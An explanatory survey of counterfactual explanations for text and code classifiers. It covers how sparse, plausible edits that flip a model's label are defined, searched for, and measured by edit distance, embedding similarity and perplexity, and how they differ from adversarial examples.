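# Plausibility and sparsity in counterfactual explanations of text and code models

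## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation of a single decision by a machine-learning model is a changed version of the input that would have led to a different decision. For example, a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, labels "I loved the film" positive and "I hated the film" negative. The second sentence is the counterfactual, and it shows that changing only the verb reverses the label.

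The same idea works on program code. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Dillig and colleagues, 2021) describes a model at Facebook that predicts whether a proposed code change will slow the software down. In the paper's running example, a developer edits a function that stores some content and then shows a confirmation dialog. The edit adds several lines and replaces a call to `genStoreHandle`, an optimised routine, with a call to the unoptimised `genHandle`. The model flags the change. The counterfactual is the same change with `genSimple` in place of `genHandle`, which the model does not flag. The developer can now suspect the `genHandle` call and set aside the other new lines, some of which might have caused a slowdown on their own.

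### The standard problem

The usual formulation goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted an explanation that a bank could give a rejected applicant without disclosing or even understanding the inside of its model. Their example is a person who earns £30,000, does not get a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. (Text had a forerunner: they cite a method by David Martens and Foster Provost that deletes words from a web page until a classifier stops labelling it "adult".) As later papers write it, the task is

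$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y', \quad \text{where } y' \neq f(x).$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $f$ is the explained model, so $f(x)$ is the decision that needs explaining. The changed input is $x'$, and $y'$ is the different output it should produce. The distance function $d$ takes two inputs and returns a small number when they are alike. "Arg min" means the $x'$ at which this distance is smallest, not the distance itself. The formula therefore selects the input nearest to $x$ among all those to which the model gives the output $y'$.

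Wachter and colleagues wrote the problem in a form that standard optimisation software can attack:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \,(f_w(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The subscript $w$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The squared term penalises missing the target output, and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts relative to distance. One solves for $x'$ with a modest $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. The optimisers that adjust the weights in ordinary training also work here, because the procedure only changes which values are adjusted, keeping the weights fixed and varying the input.

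If there are only two labels, $y'$ must be the other one. If there are more, the explanation depends on which alternative the reader has in mind. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) shows this with a reading-comprehension question about how Ann and her children will get to Linda's home. The model answers "by train" because Linda's letter says she will meet them at the train station. Editing the letter to say that she will meet them at their home on foot changes the answer to "on foot". Changing it to "by car" would require a different edit. Some papers leave the target open and require only that $f(x')$ differ from $f(x)$.

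The other choice is what to count as $f(x)$. A classifier returns the same single label each time it runs on an input, but a chatbot returns paragraphs that often differ between runs. For this reason, *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) argues that the standard definition does not carry over directly to generative systems. Its framework runs a classifier on the generator's output, which again gives a definite property to change.

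### What a highlight leaves out

A more familiar way to explain a text model is to highlight the words that affected its output. Models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A feature attribution method takes an input of $n$ tokens and returns $n$ scores, each an estimate of how much one token contributed to the output. For "I loved the film", we would expect "loved" to receive most of the total score.

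So far, the highlight and the counterfactual both point to "loved". But the highlight doesn't show whether replacing it with "liked" or "watched" would be enough to lose the positive label. Ross and colleagues' main complaint about highlights is that they don't show what would have to be different for the model to give a particular other label. In the Facebook example, a highlight on `genHandle` would send the developer to the right line but wouldn't show which replacement removes the warning.

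*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a formal version of this complaint for attribution methods that are complete (the scores add up to the gap between the model's output on this input and its average output) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). Under any such method, two models can receive identical scores for a feature even though, near the input, one model's output rises with that feature and the other's falls. Someone who sees only the scores can therefore do no better than guess whether increasing the feature will raise or lower the output. A counterfactual shows how the output responds to the one change it contains, provided that someone has run the model on the changed input.

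A counterfactual explanation establishes very little beyond the change it describes. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a toy classifier that picks an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. It would pick the mountains if she liked skiing instead, but still the cinema if she liked climbing. So "had she liked skiing, it would have been the mountains" is a correct counterfactual, while "had she liked anything other than reading, it would not have been the cinema" is false. The first statement gives a sufficient change, whereas the second claims that her liking reading was necessary, and checking that means trying every alternative activity. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods return explanations of the first kind.

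Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part in the decision, since other counterfactuals may change it. They add that counterfactuals describe what the model's output depends on, which may not match how the world works. For example, finding out whether `genSimple` runs faster requires a benchmark.

### Why text and code are harder than tables

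The optimisation method above suits tables of numbers, where a feature such as income can take any value between 30,000 and 45,000, but it has trouble with even a yes-or-no column. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. The race column holds only 0 or 1, but the optimiser produced values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4. They solved this by running the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the counterfactual closer to the original input.

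Testing every value of a two-valued column takes two runs of the model. In a text, each position is like a column with as many possible values as the vocabulary has tokens. BERT, a 2018 language model on which many of the classifiers in this literature build, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. With that vocabulary, a 20-token sentence allows about 600,000 replacements of a single token and about 170 billion replacements of two. These counts exclude insertions and deletions, which are possible in a text but not in a table with fixed columns.

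Gradients help only partly in finding a counterfactual. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and an optimiser can shift those numbers smoothly until the label flips. But the shifted embedding generally doesn't match any token in the vocabulary. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, optimise the embeddings anyway and then use a language model to turn the results back into candidate words.

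Edits to text must also keep it grammatical. Replacing "excellent" with "terrible" in "an excellent film" forces "an" to become "a", so a single change of meaning requires changing two tokens. In *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) say that methods built for tables work poorly on language because of these demands of vocabulary, grammar and context, and because the search space is large and discrete. Code is stricter still, since renaming a class only in the line that imports it breaks the program. An applicant with a different income is still a possible applicant, but replacing a verb with a random token seldom leaves a possible sentence, because most sequences of tokens are neither sentences nor programs.

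### The parts that most methods share

An editor, the program or model that proposes the changed input, has to search this space without trying every input. The explained classifier computes a probability for each label and returns the label with the highest one. An edit can shift these probabilities without changing the label, so an editor with access to them can check whether a failed edit brought the input closer to a different label.

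*Gradient attribution* helps to decide where to edit. It measures how fast the score for a label would change if a token's embedding changed slightly. This rate of change, the gradient, is a list of numbers, which the method condenses into one score per token. Ross and colleagues rank the tokens by this score and blank out the highest-scoring ones. The technique requires access to the internals of the model being explained, which users of commercial systems usually lack.

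A *masked language model* supplies the new words. It is trained to guess hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Given "There is a ___ moment", it returns a ranking of words that fit. These might include "terrible" and "dismal", the survey's examples for an editor meant to produce a negative sentence, but they might also include "great". An off-the-shelf masked model does not take the target label into account, so each suggestion has to be tested on the model being explained. BERT is a masked language model, and the Facebook classifiers began as masked language models too. Engineers first trained them to fill gaps in millions of code changes, then fine-tuned them, which means continuing the training on labelled examples of the task.

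One replacement may not be enough, and *beam search* is a way to look for combinations that takes little compute. It tries many single edits to the original text, scores the results, keeps the best few, and repeats the process from each of those. The number it keeps, called the beam width, is 3 for Ross and colleagues and 15 by default for Pope and Fern. *TIGTEC* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a related search on a short sentence about a film. The candidate "I love this movie" flips the label, so the program accepts it. "I watch this movie" does not flip the label but has the best score of the remaining candidates, so the next round of edits starts there.

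Such a search discards most branches without examining them, and many programs stop at the first success, so the closest counterfactual may well be on a branch that the program dropped. Papers still often call their edits "minimal". Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) use the word more carefully than most in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They apply it to edits that preserve much of the original, and say they have not proved that no closer counterfactual exists among all possible texts. It is safest to read "minimal" in this sense unless a paper offers such a proof.

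### Three ways to fail

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) lists three properties of a good counterfactual, and a counterfactual can fail to meet each one in a different way.

*Validity* means that the explained model really does change its output. Suppose an editor offers "I liked the film" as the counterfactual to "I loved the film", and the classifier still answers positive. The edit is small and the sentence is perfectly good English, but it explains nothing. The judge here is the explained model and nobody else. A rewrite that any human would call negative is still invalid if the classifier labels it positive. Over $N$ inputs, the flip rate measures how often an editor succeeds:

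$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)\big],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they do not.

Such failures are common. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) tested several methods, one of which simply asks a large language model for a minimal edit that would change the label. With Qwen3-32B as editor, the edits flipped a BERT classifier on 68% of film reviews but only 16% of news articles. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 92% and 42%. Reading an edit is therefore not enough to confirm that it changes the label, and the explained model has to be run on it. This holds even for a self-generated counterfactual, where the explained model is also the editor. Kalyvas and colleagues feed each edited text back to the model for a fresh classification before they count it as a success.

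Flip rates from different papers may not be comparable. The formula above counts any change of label, whereas Ross and colleagues count only changes to the intended label. The news articles in the *iFlip* test fall into four topics, so an edit meant to change the label to sports that instead changes it to business counts as a flip under the formula but not under Ross and colleagues' definition. Kalyvas and colleagues report the flip rate as "faithfulness", which more often means how well an explanation reflects what drives the output.

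*Sparsity* means changing few parts of the input. "The plot made no sense and I left after an hour" is a natural sentence, and a sentiment classifier will very probably call it negative. But it is useless as a counterfactual to "I loved the film" because nearly every word is different, so the change in label can't be traced to the verb "loved".

A counterfactual is *plausible* if the explained model could realistically receive the changed input, given the data it trained on. *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification* (Yang, Kenny and colleagues, 2020) gives an implausible example, in which an editor might change "John loved the film" to "John not the film". This changes only one word and may well flip the label, but the result is not a sentence. A similar example in Cito and colleagues replaces the function's return value with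 `await 5`, which makes no sense in the program. Nothing like it appeared in the training data, so the model may drop its warning even though the slow call to `genHandle` is still there a few lines above. A developer who trusted this counterfactual would rewrite the wrong line.

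## Why the change should be small and the result plausible

If an editor only had to flip the model's label, it could return almost any text that gets a different label. Sparsity and plausibility limit it to edits that can teach a reader something about the model, and each constraint has a separate justification.

### The case for few changes

One argument for small changes comes from how people explain things to each other. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) lists the conclusions of Tim Miller's 2019 survey of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and two of them bear on counterfactuals. People explain an event by contrasting it with another that did not happen, so someone who asks why a review was classified as negative usually wants to know why it was not classified as positive. People are also selective, and rarely if ever give the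 complete cause. Any counterfactual provides a contrast because its output is different, but only a sparse one is also selective.

Readers' preference for short explanations can't justify sparsity on its own, because they may well like a short explanation that is wrong. A better argument is that a smaller edit makes it easier to tell which replacements changed the label. Suppose an editor replaces five words and the label changes. One replacement may have been enough, the label may depend on a particular pair, or all five may be necessary. To find out, someone has to keep some of the replacements, undo the others and run the model again. For $k$ edits there are $2^k - 2$ such mixtures, so there are none for one edit, 2 for two edits and 30 for five. Cito and colleagues say that, in their experience, an explanation with more than five changed tokens is practically useless.

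Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows how a superfluous edit misleads. Two altered loan applications succeed, and they are identical except that one also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. Gender makes no difference to the model's prediction here, but an applicant who sees only the version with the extra change will conclude that she was denied the loan because she is a woman. Freiesleben therefore insists on the closest counterfactual. Checking that no smaller selection of the same edits flips the label is a weaker test, but it would also catch this error. For a handful of edits, it takes far less computation than proving that no closer counterfactual exists.

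*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) argues that optimising for sparsity forces the explanation to leave out features that the model does not use. It also reports the common worry that sparse edits can be less plausible, and describes this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

Wachter and colleagues took the demand for closeness from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who held that "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true when Q holds in the most similar possible world in which S holds. As Freiesleben recounts, Lewis thought that similar worlds must keep the laws of nature and avoid widespread violations of them, while differences in particular facts reduce similarity only a little. Lewis also admitted that the vagueness of "similar" was the weak point of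 his theory. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations that follow this theory exactly are hard to compute and interpret, and instead uses lists of feature values that guarantee a new prediction.

If we apply Lewis's idea to text, a small edit does not always lead to a nearby world. Replacing a verb with "not" changes only one word, but it breaks a rule of grammar that nearly every other sentence follows.

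### The case for plausible inputs

Yang and colleagues use this edit, "John not the film", to show what a reader loses when an editor ignores plausibility. If the classifier labels it negative, the reader can't tell whether it reacted to the missing "loved", the added "not", or a string unlike anything in its training data. "John hated the film" is less ambiguous because it resembles the sentences the classifier was trained on. Yang and colleagues add that when people imagine how things could have gone differently, they avoid alternatives that are far from a possible world.

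Editors that only delete words produce many implausible strings. *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Robeer, Bex and Feelders, 2021) gives the example "I loved how the police helped me solve my case", which a sentiment classifier labels positive. Deletion can turn this into "I how the solve case." The paper's realistic alternatives include replacing "loved" with "hated" and, separately, replacing "the police" with "the men". In its illustration, both edits change the label to negative. The second edit is the most revealing because the sentence still reads normally and only the classifier's response is odd.

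Counterfactuals should be plausible because training fits a model only to the kind of input in its training data. The model still returns a label for other inputs, but there is no reason to expect a sensible one. Pope and Fern want plausible counterfactuals because their goal is to understand how a model behaves on naturally occurring text. The constraint is only as justified as that goal, and what counts as natural depends on the model. Robeer and colleagues call a text realistic if it is indistinguishable from the others in the dataset, and point out that film reviews differ from tweets in language and grammar. A misspelt sentence without a verb could therefore be plausible for a classifier of tweets but not for a classifier of company reports.

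### Three conditions, and how adversarial examples differ

Cito and colleagues build plausibility into the definition of a counterfactual explanation. Write $g(x)$ for the correct answer on input $x$, as opposed to the model's output $f(x)$, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution from which the training data came. An edited input $x'$ then has to satisfy

$$f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad g(x') \neq g(x), \qquad x' \sim \mathcal{D}.$$

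The prediction changes, the correct answer changes too, and the edited input could have come from the same source as the original.

An adversarial example has to change the prediction, but its maker wants the correct answer to stay the same, since otherwise the model would be right to change its output. The example doesn't have to be natural. The table below applies the conditions to three edits of "John loved the film", assuming a classifier labels all three negative.

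| Edited sentence | Does the correct answer change? | Is it natural? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John hated the film" | Yes | Yes | Counterfactual explanation |
| "John adored the film" | No | Yes | Adversarial example |
| "John not the film" | It has no clear correct answer | No | Sign of fragility |

Some researchers don't accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are different things. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", and Browne and Swift consider the two formally equivalent because both solve the minimisation problem that this subject began with. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for producing each are equivalent, and derives limits on how much their results can differ.

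Freiesleben argues convincingly that an adversarial example, unlike a counterfactual, requires the model to be wrong about the edited input. The minimisation problem doesn't include this condition. A classifier of handwritten digits that never made a mistake would have no adversarial examples, because nobody could fool it. But a search could still start from a 3 and find the nearest image that the classifier labels 9, and that image would be a good counterfactual.

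No editor can enforce the condition on the correct answer, because it can't compute the correct answer for a text it has just generated. If it could, the model would be unnecessary. Cito and colleagues argue that an accurate model makes the condition redundant. If $f$ and $g$ agree on nearly all natural inputs, and $x$ and $x'$ are both natural, then a change in the prediction will nearly always come with a change in the correct answer. The editor then only has to check that the prediction changes and that $x'$ is natural.

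Even when a model is accurate on average, many of the flips an editor finds can be model errors, because the editor searches specifically for inputs that change the model's label. Suppose a model labels the original correctly but mislabels 1% of the natural rewrites that don't change the correct answer. An editor tries 1,000 of these, along with 10 rewrites that do change the answer. If the model labels all 10 correctly, the editor finds about 20 flips, and about half of those flips are adversarial examples.

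Renaming variables can make a code model fail at a repair it had previously done correctly. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) describes a test on 10 cases in which models had correctly repaired a security flaw. The researchers renamed local variables by hand, choosing names that suited the context, such as `size` for `len`. The models then failed to produce an equivalent repair in 40–70% of the cases. One model left out the necessary safety check after `plenbytes` was changed to `nbytes`. The test was small, and one person judged the results, but the edits were minor and natural.

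A high score on a benchmark doesn't rule the problem out either. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 99.24% on questions about what short programs do when they run, but about 76% after the variables were renamed. Scores fell by only about 4% on average across all the models, so each model has to be checked to see whether it is accurate enough to satisfy the condition by default.

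When the prediction flips and the correct answer does not, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. Cito and colleagues use this to find the model's mistakes. In their hypothetical example, their performance model flags a code change, and the only counterfactual alters a call that draws part of the user interface. A developer can see that this call has nothing to do with speed and conclude that the warning was a false alarm. In their experience, nonsensical counterfactuals and wrong predictions often occur together. But a nonsensical counterfactual only suggests that the original prediction is wrong, since the error may be in the prediction for the edited code.

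Taken literally, the definition would also exclude the most useful explanations of errors. Suppose a two-label classifier labels a positive review negative. If an edit switches both the prediction and the correct answer, the classifier is still wrong. A developer who wants to understand the original mistake would rather see an edit that keeps the review positive and makes the classifier label it correctly. It therefore seems better to check after the edit whether the correct answer changed than to require that change in advance.

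### Why the nearest flip is often a mistake

An editor that only minimises distance is likely to produce adversarial examples. Freiesleben explains why for images. Realistic images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and training images from different classes lie far apart in it. Most of the space around a given image therefore contains no training images, yet the model has to assign one of its few labels to every point there. The nearest point with a different label will probably lie in this empty space, where the labels are unreliable.

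Text has the same problem. Changing one word of a sentence may produce a natural sentence with the opposite meaning, but many other one-word changes produce strings that are not sentences. If one of these strings also flips the label, a search that only counts edits will rank it equally with the natural sentence.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods for turning an image of a 9 into a 7, using a simple digit classifier with an accuracy above 90%. The method of Wachter and colleagues, which only minimises distance, produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, yet the classifier gave it a very high probability of being a 7. A method that searches among the outputs of a generative model produced an image that looked much more like a real 7.

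The obvious remedy is to add plausibility to the minimisation problem. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, who also work on images, keep its condition on the label and add another:

$$q_{y'}(x') \geq \varepsilon.$$

The term $q_{y'}(x')$ measures how common $x'$ is among real inputs with the target label $y'$, and $\varepsilon$ is the lowest value the user will accept. This constraint is stricter than requiring a natural input. "John adored the film" may be a common sentence, but it is rare among negative reviews, so the constraint would exclude it as a counterfactual for the negative label. This only works if the labels that define $q_{y'}$ are correct. Sevellec and colleagues sort their training images by the labels the model assigns, so the constraint can still admit some of the model's errors.

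Sparsity does little to prevent counterfactuals that exploit quirks of the classifier. Browne and Swift cite image research in which changing a single pixel was enough, in most cases, to make a network choose at least one wrong class. Plausibility does not fully prevent the problem either. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns that a search confined to realistic images can still exploit small local quirks that reveal little about the classifier's general behavior. The renamed `plenbytes` is a similar case in code.

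Browne and Swift think that whether a counterfactual is informative depends on whether the features it changes mean something to people. A loan applicant understands what a change in income means, but a pixel has no meaning on its own. Words lie in between. A reader can understand the change from `plenbytes` to `nbytes` without learning anything about security, though they do learn something about the model.

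### What a plausibility filter can hide

One could object that an explanation should include a small edit that flips the model's output, even if the edit is odd. Browne and Swift doubt that manipulated inputs are unrealistic. Adversarial images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, and an attacker can plant them. An attacker could also rewrite code to hide a flaw. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tests detectors on functions rewritten without changing their meaning, for example by negating a branch condition, and finds that most detectors perform worse.

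This is a good reason to choose the reference distribution carefully, but not to drop the plausibility constraint. If a spam filter receives deliberate misspellings every day, misspelt messages are plausible inputs for it, and an editor should be able to propose them. Searching for any string that makes the filter fail is also a useful test of robustness, but it doesn't explain why the filter blocked a user's ordinary message.

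A harder objection is that the filter may make the classifier look more sensible than it is. Most methods judge plausibility with a second model, trained separately on what realistic inputs look like. Altmeyer and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that the explanation then partly describes this second model. The convincing 7 may get its shape from the generative model, when the classifier would have labeled a barely altered 9 as a 7. With text, a masked language model may produce "hated" but not a stray punctuation mark that would also have flipped the label. The reader would then conclude that the classifier relies on verbs, as a person would.

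Their own method prioritizes faithfulness. It searches for inputs that match what the classifier has learned about the target class, even if this differs from the real data, so the classifier limits how plausible the results can be. If it has learned an inaccurate representation of a 7, the counterfactual will look like a poor 7.

Implausible-looking explanations can be valuable because they can reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats counterfactuals as a way to detect such shortcuts. If an edit gets a face classified as smiling without changing any feature related to smiling, the model may be relying on an accidental pattern in its training data. Some measures of quality would penalise this kind of edit. Kalyvas and colleagues, for instance, compute the share of edits that fall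 on words human annotators marked as evidence. That is a reasonable test of whether the edits agree with human judgement, but a model that relies on an artefact will score badly when its counterfactual reveals the artefact.

An artefact that the model picked up in training is present in the training data, so an edit that adds it can be plausible. If many negative reviews contain the score "3/10", for example, a filter based on those reviews should let through an edit that adds it. But the best test of whether the score alone is enough to change the prediction is a glowing review that ends in "3/10", and such text hardly ever occurs in the data, so the filter may reject it. For anyone auditing a model, it makes sense to loosen the filter and keep a list of the flips it rejects.

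In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) propose changing the model instead of filtering its explanations. They note that a model can have plausible counterfactuals and still be highly vulnerable to implausible ones, so a plausible explanation does not prove that the model is sound. Their procedure generates counterfactuals during training, penalises the model when these differ from real examples of the target class, and uses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples. This made the counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible and the models more robust, but the method does not help someone who has to explain a model they cannot retrain.

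### When the smallest change is the wrong one

The best counterfactual also depends on what its reader wants to do with it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, from contesting, which means demanding that someone revoke a decision already made. In their example, an automated system has rejected Kenji's job application. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white, but this is a larger change by the chosen measure. Kenji can act on the first fact, but a system that reports only the smallest change will never show him the second, which gives him grounds for a complaint.

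A single counterfactual will rarely both offer recourse and reveal discrimination, because recourse needs features that a person can change, while complaints of discrimination usually concern features that they can't. Checking for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals. A model might still reject an applicant if only their race were changed to white or only their gender to male, but accept them if both were changed. With one alternative value for each of $n$ protected features, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations to try. A company that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can pick a harmless one. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

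Other work also prefers small changes but puts another requirement first. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which explains the behaviour of smart environments, discards changes to anything the user cannot control, such as the weather, then ranks the rest by size. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) argues against changes too small to mean anything to the reader, and uses a vocabulary of the user's own categories to decide which differences count.

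Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlowNet*, let the user set the balance for tables of data. Their subtitle promises to move "from minimal changes to meaningful" explanations. Each candidate gets a score for validity, closeness, plausibility and sparsity, and the method multiplies the four scores after raising each to a power between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. A power of 0 switches a criterion off. The sparsity score for $k$ changed features is

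$$R_s = e^{-\max(k-1,\,0)},$$

so at full weight a second changed feature cuts the total to about 37% of what it would otherwise be, and a third cuts it to about 14%. Even here, few changes remain the default.

Experiments with readers don't settle which constraint should come first. In a pilot study by Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), reported in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, people preferred the closest counterfactual in only 64% of cases. But *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found that beginners learned an unfamiliar, abstract task better from the closest counterfactuals than from ones that a program had selected as plausible. The plausible ones differed more from what the participants had just tried, and may have been harder to take in. Beginners also didn't yet know what was normal in the task,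 so they could hardly benefit from examples that respected it. A developer who knows what ordinary code looks like may benefit more from plausible examples.

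## Measuring the size of an edit and the plausibility of the result

An editor needs numerical measures of both the size of an edit and the plausibility of the result to trade one off against the other. Several formulas exist for each, and the choice of formula can determine which counterfactual the editor selects.

### Counting edits

The simplest measure of size is the number of changed tokens. If the editor only replaces tokens, $x$ and $x'$ have the same length $n$, and the count is

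$$k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \neq x'_i].$$

Counting the positions where two texts differ no longer measures the size of the edit once the editor inserts or deletes something. Putting "Sadly" in front of a sentence moves every later word one place to the right, so nearly every position differs although only one word is new.

*Levenshtein distance* avoids the problem. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, usually with whole words as the units. A program finds it by filling in a table. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of the original and the first $j$ words of the edited text, with $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. Then

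$$D(i,j) = \min\big\{D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+\mathbf{1}[x_i \neq x'_j]\big\}.$$

The options inside the brackets are deleting a word, inserting one, and replacing one. Replacing a word adds nothing to the distance if the two words already match. The last cell of the table contains $\text{Lev}(x,x')$.

Two changed words matter more in a tweet than in a long review, so papers usually divide by length. Ross and colleagues divide by the number of words in the original, written $|x|$:

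$$d_{\text{lev}}(x,x') = \frac{\text{Lev}(x,x')}{|x|}.$$

*A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) uses the same formula as one of several distances that its search can minimise. The value can exceed 1 if the edited text is longer than the original. Turning "Great film" into "I walked out after twenty minutes" takes six edits, which gives a distance of 3. Kalyvas and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text instead, which keeps the result between 0 and 1 and gives lower distances when an editor adds material. Doubling the length of a review with new sentences gives a distance of 1 by the first formula and 0.5 by theirs.

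### Comparing grammar and meaning

Levenshtein distance treats every word alike and doesn't reflect how the words fit together. *Tree edit distance* compares the grammar of the two texts. A parser turns each sentence into a tree of words and phrases, and the distance is the smallest number of nodes one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other. Gilo and Markovitch divide this distance by the number of words in the original, and for longer texts they add up the distances of the individual sentences. If the nodes contain only grammatical categories, such as noun or adjective, replacing one adjective with another adds nothing to the distance.

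*Cosine similarity* is meant to compare meanings. A sentence encoder, which is a network that turns a whole text into one embedding $e(x)$, processes both versions, and the score measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction:

$$\cos(x,x') = \frac{e(x)\cdot e(x')}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(x')\rVert}, \qquad d_{\cos}(x,x') = \frac{1-\cos(x,x')}{2}.$$

The second expression is Gilo and Markovitch's way of turning the similarity into a distance between 0 and 1.

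These measures can disagree about which of two counterfactuals is closer. Take the nine-word review "The acting was dull and the plot was thin" and two positive versions of it:

| | "The acting was not dull and the plot was not thin" | "The acting was superb and the story was clever" |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level Levenshtein distance | 2/9 | 3/9 |
| Tree edit distance, grammatical categories only | at least 2/9 | 0 |

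The negated version is closer by Levenshtein distance, since it only inserts "not" twice, but the other version is closer by tree edit distance because it replaces nouns with nouns and adjectives with adjectives. Either could be closer by cosine similarity, depending on the encoder, and many encoders capture negation poorly.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", a pair that human annotators gave a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Cao then negated the first sentence and ran nine encoders. Eight rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, in one case by 0.94 to 0.82, and the ninth rated them equal. Results were better on average in Cao's main test, where the encoders rated the paraphrase as closer than the negation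 77% of the time on pairs that annotators had rated above 0.8, but only about half the time on pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8. Similarity scores can also miss a negation in longer texts. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants and the same sentence with "very well" added had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

An encoder's insensitivity to negation is less of a problem for sentiment counterfactuals, because the edit has to reverse the judgement. An encoder that fully registered the reversal would penalise the change the task requires. One that mostly ignores negation measures whether the topic has stayed the same. If the labels are themselves topics, however, every valid edit has to lower the score. In the *iFlip* tests, Wang, Wang and Feldhus recorded an average similarity of 0.90 on film reviews and 0.46 on news articles,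 using the same editor and procedure. Kalyvas and colleagues think that no single distance captures textual similarity, and report both edit distance and cosine similarity.

### Perplexity and the loss ratio

Perplexity is the commonest stand-in for the plausibility of a text. Wang, Wang and Feldhus compute it with GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that predicts each token from the ones before it. For a counterfactual with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$,

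$$\text{PPL}(x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 60 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/60. The probability of a whole text is a product with one factor per token, so without dividing by $n$, adding an ordinary sentence would make any text look far less plausible.

Very low perplexity may indicate unnatural text, although papers often mark the metric as "lower is better". *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 25.4 for real web text, and notes that highly repetitive text scores far below that value and near-random text far above it. A better target is therefore the perplexity of ordinary text of the same kind, or of the original input.

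Ross and colleagues build the comparison with the original into their score. They make $N$ copies of a text of $N$ tokens, hide a different token in each copy, and have a masked language model guess it. The average loss over the copies is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid \text{all other tokens of } x), \qquad r = \frac{L(x')}{L(x)}.$$

They aim for a ratio $r$ of 1.0, meaning the edited text is as predictable as the original. The score is slow to compute. A film review in their data has about 230 tokens, so each version needs about 230 copies, and the calculation takes about 16.5 seconds per review, slightly longer than finding the edit.

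Averaging the loss over tokens can hide one absurd word in a long text. If the word adds 10 to the total loss of a 230-token review, the average rises by only about 0.04. Averaging over many reviews can also hide bad edits, because ratios of 0.7 and 1.3 average to 1.0, so it helps to look at the worst ratios too.

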